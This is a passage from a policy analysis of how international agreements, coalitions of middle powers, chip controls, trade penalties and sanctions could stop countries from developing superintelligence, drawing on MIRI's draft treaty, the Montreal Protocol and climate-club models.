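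MIRI expects nearly all other countries to join after the founders, some of them reluctantly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest test, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed it from the start. Their backing brought in most countries that were willing to go without nuclear weapons, but not the few that wanted them most, such as India, Israel and Pakistan.

The United States and China would have more leverage over holdouts with AI chips than they had with uranium. If the United States and its allies refused to supply a holdout but China did not, Huawei could offer to sell it chips, although Chinese companies already complain of shortages. If China also refused, the holdout would have almost nobody left to buy from.

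This would do nothing about the chips that third countries already have. If they hold about 10% of the world's stock, they have about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on Stanford HAI's total. Many of these chips are in data centres owned by American companies, which would have to obey the agreement at home. The real gap is locally owned clusters like Mistral's, and because of them a joint halt might gain only a couple of years unless more countries joined.

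### What the two governments agreed in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on guardrails, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a little more. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout.

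*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither government explained which incidents would call for a warning. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the AI safety channel and what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

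At their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open. The new American restrictions on rented chips came out the same week.

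None of the reported agreements sets up compute monitoring. An incident channel works only if the country that had the incident chooses to use it, while inspections are meant for cases where a government would rather keep quiet. The American position also leaves little room for an international inspectorate. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

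The talks could still be a first step toward monitoring. MIRI proposes to build its agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, and an incident channel fits that first stage. To get from there to monitoring, the governments would need to send people who can discuss it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that the Americans sent technical experts to talks in Geneva in 2024, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

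They would also have to decide whether chip controls are negotiable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between making technology deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly. Access to chips is probably one of the most valuable things the United States could offer China in return for inspections. If it granted that access in a deal over tariffs or farm exports, it would have less to offer later. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

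### How a coalition of middle powers would start and grow

The middle-power proposal is meant for a world where the superpowers don't agree. Countries could sign without immediately provoking anyone, because the agreement would bind them only once the signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, they could see how many others were willing to join, and nobody would have to confront a superpower while the group was too weak to have any effect.

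Once the agreement takes effect, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services, with heavier penalties for dangerous research. Each new member would make it harder to stay out. Under the proposal, the turning point would come when the coalition is large enough that either superpower could seriously damage the other by joining. Both would then have a reason to join first, because the one left outside would face a coalition of nearly every other country.

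The ten-state game from the environmental treaties shows how this could work. Each state loses 3.5 by restraining itself and gains 1 for every state that does so, and the coalition gets stuck at four members. Suppose each member also imposes a loss of 0.4 on every outsider, without losing anything itself. With four members, an outsider still stays out, because it gets 2.4 outside and would get only 1.5 inside. Joining becomes worthwhile only once there are seven members, when an outsider gets 4.2 outside and would get 4.5 inside. An eighth state then joins, and the remaining two follow.

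An entry threshold can get a coalition past such a point, because countries that sign give up nothing until enough others have signed. But the threshold has to be high enough, and nobody has shown that 20% is. The game also assumes that penalties don't hurt the members imposing them, but a member that stops buying American AI services loses something too.

The 20% conditions for GDP and population also depend on different countries. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have well over 20% of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. They would need roughly 900 million more people, which is more than the combined population of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. India's population would be enough by itself, but India plans large data centres of its own and has stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years. Neither condition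 covers chips, so the agreement could also enter into force without any important chip supplier.

### Could the United States pick off members one by one?

Critics object that the proposal relies on members sharing the burden of retaliation, while the United States can deal with them separately. It could threaten one government with tariffs and offer another a better trade deal, making it look attractive for both to leave early. A co-author accepted the objection and said the first version had not dealt with it. Very heavy penalties for leaving might help, but the co-author replied that the coalition ultimately depends on governments that really believe in the danger. Leaders who expect even a successful American superintelligence to end their country's independence would be hard to tempt away.

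The reply is reasonable for a government with that belief, but it narrows the membership a lot. The 20% conditions can't be met without large countries, and some of them would probably join for milder reasons, such as resentment of American technology companies. Penalties for leaving might also discourage these countries from signing. The G7's exemption of American companies from the global minimum tax suggests that even rich allies give way when Washington threatens to retaliate.

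A second objection is that American or Chinese leaders may accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they think superintelligence is two to five years away. The author agreed that this was plausible, but hoped that severe economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while the middle powers prepared stronger measures.

### Which suppliers would give the group leverage?

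According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), American AI companies need lithography machines, optics, wafers, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, which in turn need American processors, models and cloud services. The four most important suppliers, including Taiwan, compare roughly as follows.

| Supplier | What it could withhold | When American companies would notice | What it needs from the US |
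|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Almost at once | Factory machines, and protection against China |
| South Korea | Much of the fast memory | Soon, though the American company Micron also makes it | AI chips and a military alliance |
| Japan | Materials, wafers and factory equipment | When factories had used up their stocks | AI chips and a military alliance |
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Over several years | A light source developed in San Diego, and NATO |

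Without Taiwan or South Korea, the group would have little that could affect a training run within a year.

Almost all of this leverage is over the United States rather than China. China already can't buy the most advanced Dutch machines, and a wider embargo would hurt China much less than it would hurt Nvidia. If Taiwan and South Korea cut off American companies, Huawei's small output would become a larger share of the world's new AI chips. The American government would probably see that as helping its main rival, even if the coalition applied the same rules to both countries.

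The United States has shown that it can respond quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most advanced models. According to Brookings, Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Brookings expects that even a milder middle-power project, aimed only at keeping some independence in AI, could prompt threats over chip licences, cloud contracts and security ties. Japan's planned national AI cluster, for example, will need about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Stockpiles and several sources of supply would make such threats less effective, but Brookings advises against using the suppliers' position as a weapon at all.

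Japan, South Korea and the European Union have also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that coordinates AI supply chains. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send it. A compute agreement that cut off chips to American companies would almost certainly count as such an initiative.

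The suppliers could probably get more from their position if at least one superpower backed them. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council admit states with specific leverage over AI development, and all four suppliers would have a good case for a seat.

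## What could persuade a holdout to join?

A coalition that controls the supply of chips can penalize countries for staying out by refusing to sell to them, and induce them to join by promising to sell to any member. Both work because a country that needs new chips every year or two will compare what it gets inside the agreement with what it gets outside.

### What could members offer?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes access to advanced chips as a key incentive. Countries without certified regulation could not import them. Countries that host data centres would care most, because their data-centre businesses would lose customers if they couldn't replace their hardware. The incentive would be weaker for an indifferent state, which has little use for thousands of chips, and for a rival, which wants them mainly for the programme it would have to give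 up if it joined.

MIRI suggests that members share their computing clusters for socially beneficial AI applications. Wealthier members would also give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs, and the founders would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive. This support would suit small countries worried about the cost. Sharing clusters would also partly provide the regional pools of processors that participants at the Barbados summit asked for.

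*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes letting each country choose which benefits it receives. The options include subsidised use of frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the programme from the start, partly because some poorer countries feel that the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology fell short of what was promised.

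O'Keefe also expects competition from China, which may offer technology with fewer conditions. That competition has grown, because anyone can now download a Chinese model close to the frontier for free. Subsidised access to an American model is therefore a weaker incentive than it was in 2024. Computing capacity has weakened less as an incentive, because countries still need chips to run the free models. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs dozens of H100s just to hold its weights.

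Access to useful AI applications might also make some governments less interested in building frontier models themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends that the United States support AI applications abroad to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute (CNAS, 2025). A health ministry that wants to read X-rays faster may not mind where the model was trained. But the offer would do little to persuade a government that wants its own model for prestige or because it doesn't trust foreign suppliers.

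Rivals that race out of fear might want a security guarantee, but they would probably put more trust in the right to inspect each other's data centres. The American guarantees to West Germany and Japan promised protection against a third country, whereas the United States and China would have to reassure each other. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded twenty years later.

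| Offer | Holdouts it would attract most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Hosts | A country that leaves may keep them |
| Time on members' clusters | Indifferent states, and countries with researchers but few chips | Members can cut it off |
| Cheap access to models | Indifferent states | Free open-weight models compete with it |
| Technical help and cash | Poorer indifferent states | Probably too little to replace a host's income |
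| Payment of monitoring costs | Small countries | It removes a cost but adds no benefit |
| Security guarantees | Rivals afraid of falling behind | The promise has to come from the countries they fear |

### What if a member leaves and keeps the chips?

O'Keefe warns that a country might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Suppose a coalition gave a new member 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, these chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about nine and a half months. If the compute needed to reach the same capability fell threefold each year, a country that left after two years could reach it with the coalition's chips in 32 days.

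Under MIRI's agreement, a state that withdraws has to help neutralise its chip clusters over the following 12 months. The training run would take only nine and a half months, so the rule works only if inspectors stay in the buildings throughout, and a government that left to race would have strong reason to expel them.

Giving a holdout time on a cluster in another member's territory is safer than giving it hardware, which it could keep if it later left the agreement. Before leaving, it could still use a model's answers to train a smaller model of its own, but limits on use would slow this down.

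A reward that members can easily take back is worth less to the country that receives it. A government that remembers how an American order made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026 will ask for chips in its own territory. Members could agree if the chips stayed in monitored data centres or if the hardware blocked forbidden uses. O'Keefe regards the hardware option as more speculative.

### Certifying a whole country

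Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would oversee individual companies, which should reduce the danger of international inspectors stealing trade secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

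If Brazil lost its certificate, a Brazilian developer could no longer sell its AI model to customers in member countries. A Brazilian carmaker that used the model to run its factory could also lose its exports, so it would have to find a certified supplier or press the government to fix the law. Brazil's data centres would also have trouble getting new chips.

Each member would prefer to let the others enforce the ban while it kept trading. The proposal would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification, at least after some lead time, so a country that kept buying from Brazil would risk its own certificate. Unlike under most agreements, enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it.

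The scheme is relatively cheap for poorer countries, because the organization could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it. It should therefore attract countries that are indifferent about joining and countries that host data centers selling to foreign customers.

The proposal would do much less about rivals because it covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A country could regulate its companies well enough to keep its certificate and still run a secret military project. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expect military arms control to take longer, but for an agreement against superintelligence, it excludes some of the projects that matter most.

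### Would trade law allow it?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid import and export bans and require governments to treat all members alike. The rules include exceptions for protecting human life and health and for essential security interests. A coalition would probably rely on these exceptions but could not assume they cover every measure. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that a government can't decide entirely for itself when the security exception applies.

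Certification should be easier to defend than a list of friendly countries, because the exceptions for life and health don't permit arbitrary discrimination. If the coalition certified an ally and rejected another country with equally strict laws, the rejected country would have a good case.

Retaliation is likely to be a bigger problem than litigation. A WTO case takes years, and the winner usually gets no more than permission to impose its own trade restrictions. A large country can threaten such restrictions immediately, as the United States did in the dispute over the global minimum tax.

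### Members that want the outsiders' models

A ban on outside AI also hurts the customers who use it. Two Republican committee chairs in the US House reported in November 2026 that American companies large and small are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They warned that removing the models later would take years. The Record's article on the report, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, mentions Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

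If China were outside the coalition, these companies would lobby against an import ban. The ban would also be awkward to enforce. Members can block payments to a foreign company that runs a model on its own servers, but a user that has downloaded the weights pays nobody and imports nothing more. Members would have to check what software their own companies were running.

Members could apply the ban only to models released after the agreement began. This would spare most existing customers and would fit MIRI's draft, which lets people go on using old models. But the penalty would be weaker at first, and a developer that gives its models away and earns little from members would never lose much.

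### How big does the penalty have to be?

In the ten-state game, a state that leaves a coalition of five or more gains 2.5, so a penalty of at least 2.5 on every outsider removes the gain from leaving a coalition of any size. At exactly 2.5, a state does equally well inside and outside, so the table uses a penalty of 3 to avoid ties.

| Members | A member who stays gets | One who leaves gets, without a penalty | One who leaves gets, with a penalty of 3 |
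|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | 6 |

The penalty also brings new members in. With four states inside, an outsider gets 1 if it stays out and 1.5 if it becomes the fifth member, so it joins. Each remaining state faces the same choice, and all ten end up inside.

A reward of 2.5 for joining would have the same effect on the newcomers. If four founders paid this to each of the other six states, the total would be 15, or 3.75 per founder. Each founder would end up with 2.75, much better than the 0.5 it gets in a coalition of four. But a founder that left while the others kept the arrangement going would get 9. Large rewards therefore make the countries that pay them less reliable members. The best inducements are worth a lot to the recipient but little to the giver, such as a share of a cluster that would otherwise stand idle at night.

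Penalizing outsiders hurts members less as the coalition grows. Suppose a member loses 0.1 for every outsider it punishes, because it gives up some trade. Four members punishing six outsiders would lose 0.6 each, more than the 0.5 they gain from restraint, so they would be worse off than without a coalition until somebody joined. Seven members punishing three outsiders would lose 0.3 each from a gain of 3.5. Once all ten countries have joined, there is nobody left to punish and members lose nothing. A small coalition might therefore start with the penalties that hurt its own members least and leave general trade restrictions until it has grown.

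The game also shows why rivals are hard to persuade. The penalty must be at least as large as what a state loses by restraining itself, minus the 1 it gains from its own restraint. A state that expected to lose 9.5 by giving up its AI programme would join only if the penalty were at least 8.5, more than three times the penalty that keeps the other nine in the agreement.

### Nordhaus's climate club

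In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out a similar design for climate policy. Members would set a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, since its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

Nordhaus found, as Barrett had, that only very small coalitions form without a tariff. Ten identical countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level, only twice what it would be with no cooperation.

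Even a fairly low tariff changes this a lot. In a model that combines climate economics with international trade, it produced high participation for carbon prices up to $50 a ton. Nordhaus presented the modelling at IIASA, a research institute, which reported that a majority of the world's regions would join at $25 or $50 and that countries were more likely to take part at lower carbon prices (IIASA, 2014).

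Each country compares the tariff it would face outside the agreement with the burden of complying. A duty to register large data centres is like a low carbon price, so a modest penalty might be enough to make most countries accept it. A ban on frontier training is more like a very high carbon price, at least for countries that could otherwise do the training. A coalition might therefore attract more members by asking for registration first and limits later, though algorithms would keep improving during the delay.

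Nordhaus's tariff would also put pressure on countries that an AI import ban would barely affect. A country might sell members $100 billion of goods a year but only $200 million of AI services. If members banned these services, it would lose $200 million in sales. A 3% tariff on its goods would raise up to $3 billion, although customers in member countries would pay part of that. The ban is easier to justify because it targets the activity that members object to, but it is a small threat to most countries.

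The paper distinguishes between external penalties, such as tariffs, and internal ones, in which members punish a defector by reducing their own efforts. Internal penalties are a poor choice for AI because members would punish a country for racing by starting to race themselves. If a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, they would add to the danger they had joined to avoid.

Members can have different duties. Iverson (2024) models a climate club with two tiers, in which the outer tier must charge a fixed fraction of the inner tier's carbon price or face tariffs. In the model, the stable inner tier is just the United States and the European Union. This cuts emissions 4.5 times as much as countries would without coordination, but only a third as much as would be efficient.

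An AI agreement could require full inspections only in countries with large AI industries, and ask the rest just to report large clusters and refuse to host prohibited training runs. A third of the ideal effort would help against ordinary accidents, but it would help little in a weakest-link game, where everyone's safety depends on the country that does the least.

These results come from models that assume members actually impose the tariffs. Nordhaus also cites Barrett's review of existing treaties, which found that very few treaties on global public goods got countries to do much more than they would have anyway. Those few included external penalties.

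### Why did every country join the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful treaty with a trade penalty. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The treaty first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments ended almost all production. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

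The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. This is a better kind of threshold than the GDP and population conditions in the middle-power proposal, because it measured what the treaty was meant to control. The equivalent for AI would be a share of the world's compute.

Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to stop buying non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it followed the rules anyway, much as a certified country could under Trager and colleagues' scheme. In 1993 members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, such as some electronics, and decided it wasn't feasible. A ban on goods made with the help of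 uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

The Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, gave poorer countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also agreed to set up a fund to pay these countries' additional costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had refused to sign without financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

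The Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably mattered most to countries that depended on trade with members. A country that made no CFCs would have lost its supply by staying out. South Korea made its own CFCs but exported cars and electronics to members, and it joined in 1992. The fund was probably more important for China and India, which had large home markets. But the fund and the export ban came within three years of each other, so we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed.

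Other factors must explain why the richest countries joined, since many of them ratified before the trade bans began. The United States expected the health benefits to be many times greater than the costs. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and alternatives soon came onto the market. The Paris climate agreement achieved nearly universal membership without a penalty, so high membership alone doesn't prove that a penalty works. It is more impressive that so many countries joined and then made deep cuts in CFCs. The trade bans helped with that partly by preventing leakage, since a company could not move to a non-member and sell CFCs back to its old customers.

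For AI, combining a supply ban with a fund looks promising for hosts and indifferent states, most of which import their chips. But rivals have no equivalent of the new refrigerants, because a government that wants the world's most capable AI would not regard an older model as a substitute.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Even without a treaty, a bill in the US Congress would make chip exports depend on the buying country's laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain safeguards. It would also ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version on March 25, 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version.

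The export ban would prevent the most obvious kind of leakage. If the bill only stopped construction at home, American companies could ship the same chips to new sites in Canada or the Gulf. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race.

As an inducement, though, the bill sets many conditions. The government of the importing country would have to approve AI products before release. It would also need laws that share the economic gains with workers and laws that stop data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate, deny them subsidies, make sure they create union jobs, and let local communities reject them. The ban would begin the day the bill became law, before the United States itself had passed any of these measures. Probably no country would qualify at first,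 so the ban would start as a nearly complete embargo.

The conditions also don't target frontier training. Approval before release comes after a model has been trained, and a developer that kept its model for internal use might never need approval. The text sets no compute threshold and requires no inspections in other countries. It also doesn't set out a procedure for deciding which foreign laws are comparable, so the Commerce Department would have to work that out.

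A narrower bill could require only what a host can realistically deliver, such as a register of large clusters, checks on customers and access for inspectors. That would be close to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but enacted by one country, and it would still depend on American politics. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* gives the moratorium bill little chance in the current Congress, although support among Democrats is growing. If both houses don't pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

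### What Pax Silica offers

The United States already has a club built around AI hardware, Pax Silica, but membership doesn't involve monitoring training. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026, though some press reports give 24.

*Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) reproduces the declaration, in which signatories promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, from minerals and chips to frontier models. They also agree to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology. According to the Atlantic Council, members get a "concierge" service that helps them buy American AI products.

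More practical benefits followed in June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes a service for partners that ship AI supply-chain goods through Panama, an app to speed up shipments, $50 million in U.S. funding for the platform, and a training school with Stanford University. Ten more signatories joined at that month's summit, including the Netherlands, which had earlier declined U.S. invitations to sign.

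Pax Silica's growth shows that many governments want a place in the American supply chain. It is little evidence of what they would give up for one, because signing requires almost nothing of them. In the ten-state game, if each state gave up less than 1 by restraining itself, every state would do so without any reward.

The club may even make a monitoring agreement harder to reach. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a further declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. A government that signed the declaration would have to explain why it now wants limits on training.

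In November, the United States and nine other members went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration sets up five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). If the working groups agreed on how data centres should check their customers, a compute coalition could use the same rules. Several signatories host or plan large data centres, so the declaration would be a useful place to start.

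Chips are also a weaker reward if outsiders can buy them. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has defended sales of some Nvidia chips to China. China gets those chips without joining anything. A coalition that wanted to use chips as a reward would have to stop its members from making such separate deals.

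### Resentment of a club with ranks

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small set of close American allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under an arms embargo could not buy advanced chips, and most of the world was in between. The Atlantic Council reports that India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to being in the middle group because it implied they had to stay at least a generation behind the frontier.

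All three have since joined Pax Silica, which puts more weight on what members can contribute, such as engineers, energy or money. This suggests that they objected to the ranking, not to working with the United States on controls. But they also got a much easier deal, so the change of tone may not fully explain why they joined.

China remains outside and has made a similar complaint. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that a few countries can't define AI governance for everyone. A coalition of American allies that invited China later would have to overcome this suspicion, especially if China had no part in writing the rules.

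Certification avoids some of the resentment, because any country can pass the test. But if an agreement froze AI development at its current level, the countries with the best models and the most chips would keep their lead. India cited a similar inequality when it refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sharing clusters and limiting what the leading countries may do with their existing models would make that lead less valuable.

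### Does a better offer encourage waiting?

If members improve their offer each time a country refuses, other countries learn to refuse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India is the standard example. MIRI's plan has a milder version of this problem, because a small country saves money by joining later if the founders pay for the expensive early years of monitoring.

The temptation is greatest in the weakest-link game, where each state gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves. If nine have joined, the tenth would gain 6.5 by joining, so it needs no payment. But its decision is worth 10 to each of the other nine, or 90 in total, so it can pretend to be reluctant and ask for a large share of that. Every state would like to join last, and if they all wait to do so, none will join.

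Members could promise early joiners any better terms they later give to other countries. A country would then lose nothing by signing first, and the coalition's negotiators would have a reason to refuse a latecomer's demands, because any concession would also go to the early joiners. The Montreal Protocol's fund worked somewhat like this. China and India obtained it by holding out, but poorer countries that had already joined could also draw on it.

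Rewards could also shrink over time. A coalition might set aside cluster time for countries that join in the first year, offer half as much in the second, and offer none after that. This schedule would be hard to keep if a country with 100,000 chips asked for the original terms in the third year. Members would probably give in, and the country would expect them to.

A start date for the penalties is easier to keep, because members have to act to postpone it. The Montreal Protocol's members set January 1993 as the start of the ban on exporting CFCs to non-members, and South Korea and India both joined in 1992.

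## What can members do about a country that still refuses?

Some governments would turn down every offer. Members could then start with the people and companies they already govern, because a holdout's AI project may depend on foreign money, equipment and staff.

### Rules for members' own people and companies

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* forbids members from assisting prohibited research, meaning work that would bring superintelligence much closer or make forbidden training harder to detect. Assistance includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing the research, and supplying it with controlled tools or chips. The ban covers so many activities because a company can divide a project among countries. In MIRI's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country, who remotely operates chips in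 a third. Any of the three countries that belonged to the agreement would have to stop the part under its jurisdiction.

These "do-not-assist" duties cover work that a chip embargo would not stop. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A holdout could run such experiments with chips it already has, but it would still need people who know which experiments to try.

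MIRI says the duties follow people and organisations, so a member's citizens could not escape them by moving abroad. The treaty text is less clear, because it requires each government not to assist prohibited research and to prevent it by anyone "within its jurisdiction", which may not include a citizen living abroad. Many countries already prosecute their citizens for bribing foreign officials, wherever the bribery happens, and members could write similar laws for AI.

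*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill proposed by Sanders and Casar, would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who break its ban and a "corporate death penalty" on companies that do. These penalties would deter a company with offices and customers in the United States, but they would have less effect on a researcher who had left the country for good.

### Researchers who emigrate

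MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. In MIRI's post on cheating, the author's gut estimate is that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate if the 500 best researchers stopped working. If that is roughly right, a few dozen researchers who moved to a holdout could help it a lot.

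The gentlest remedy is to offer AI researchers other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre founded in 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research, to keep them from selling their skills. MIRI wants a similar programme for AI researchers. Paying 500 people $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, which large economies could easily afford. A holdout would have to offer the researchers more.

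Members would also interview former AI researchers and keep track of their jobs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text, also included monitoring their whereabouts, but the later version leaves this out.

MIRI also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a non-member country to do forbidden work. One legal problem is that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to leave any country, including one's own. Governments may restrict that right for national security, but only as far as necessary. An exit ban on one person with a job offer from a secret laboratory might meet that standard, but a ban on everyone who has ever trained a large model probably wouldn't.

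Once researchers have moved to a holdout, members can do little unless the researchers travel abroad. Extradition treaties usually require the act to be a crime in both countries, and a holdout is unlikely to have made its own AI programme illegal. Many researchers are also not citizens of the country where they work. If an Indian engineer leaves California for a laboratory in Bangalore, the United States has a weak claim to control what she does there.

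There is also a moral objection to members restricting these people for what they might do with skills they acquired legally. A ban on teaching and publishing also restricts speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether such a ban is constitutional.

Some governments have gone much further to stop nuclear programmes. Israel has killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists, including more than a dozen in June 2025. MIRI's draft lists only hardware, facilities and other assets as targets, but it does not explicitly protect researchers. An attack on a working data centre could also kill its staff. A treaty could at least forbid members from deliberately targeting researchers.

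### From sanctions to air strikes

If a holdout continues anyway, MIRI's draft lets members take "protective actions". Except in emergencies, they must first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

Targeted sanctions would freeze the foreign accounts of the AI company and its directors, and deny the directors visas. They do little harm to members and mostly spare the rest of the holdout's population. But they work best on people who have money abroad, and the staff of a military laboratory may not have any there.

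Members can embargo the whole country, refusing to sell it chips, server parts, power equipment and eventually almost everything else. But a holdout with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days, while economic pressure usually takes months or years to change a government's policy. North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons under some of the strictest sanctions in the world. An embargo would work better against a country that still had to import most of its chips.

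Cyber operations can work faster. MIRI mentions Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation. Attackers could disrupt a training run by damaging the cooling system or corrupting the saved copies of the model. Developers save their progress regularly, so an attack that only interrupted the run might set them back a few hours. Secrecy would also be difficult, because the draft requires a public statement about every protective action as soon as security permits, and a cyberattack often works only while the target doesn't know about it.

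Seizing chips is fairly easy while they are on a ship or in a member's port. Seizing them inside a holdout would require troops, so members would be more likely to bomb the data centre or its power supply. A large data centre is an easy target, but the holdout can move the servers elsewhere and copy the model's weights onto a pocket-sized drive. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 1,000 H100s in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes and fit in one or two lorries.

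### Who decides to escalate?

MIRI leaves much of the decision to individual members, while the middle-power plan fixes the penalties in advance and has all members apply them together.

| | MIRI's draft | Middle-power plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or about to start | Red lines that members agree on beforehand |
| Who acts | Any member, alone if necessary | All members at once |
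| Economic measures | Normally come before protective actions | Rise from export controls to full economic isolation |
| Force | A last resort, which the Executive Council reviews afterwards | Self-defence in extreme cases |

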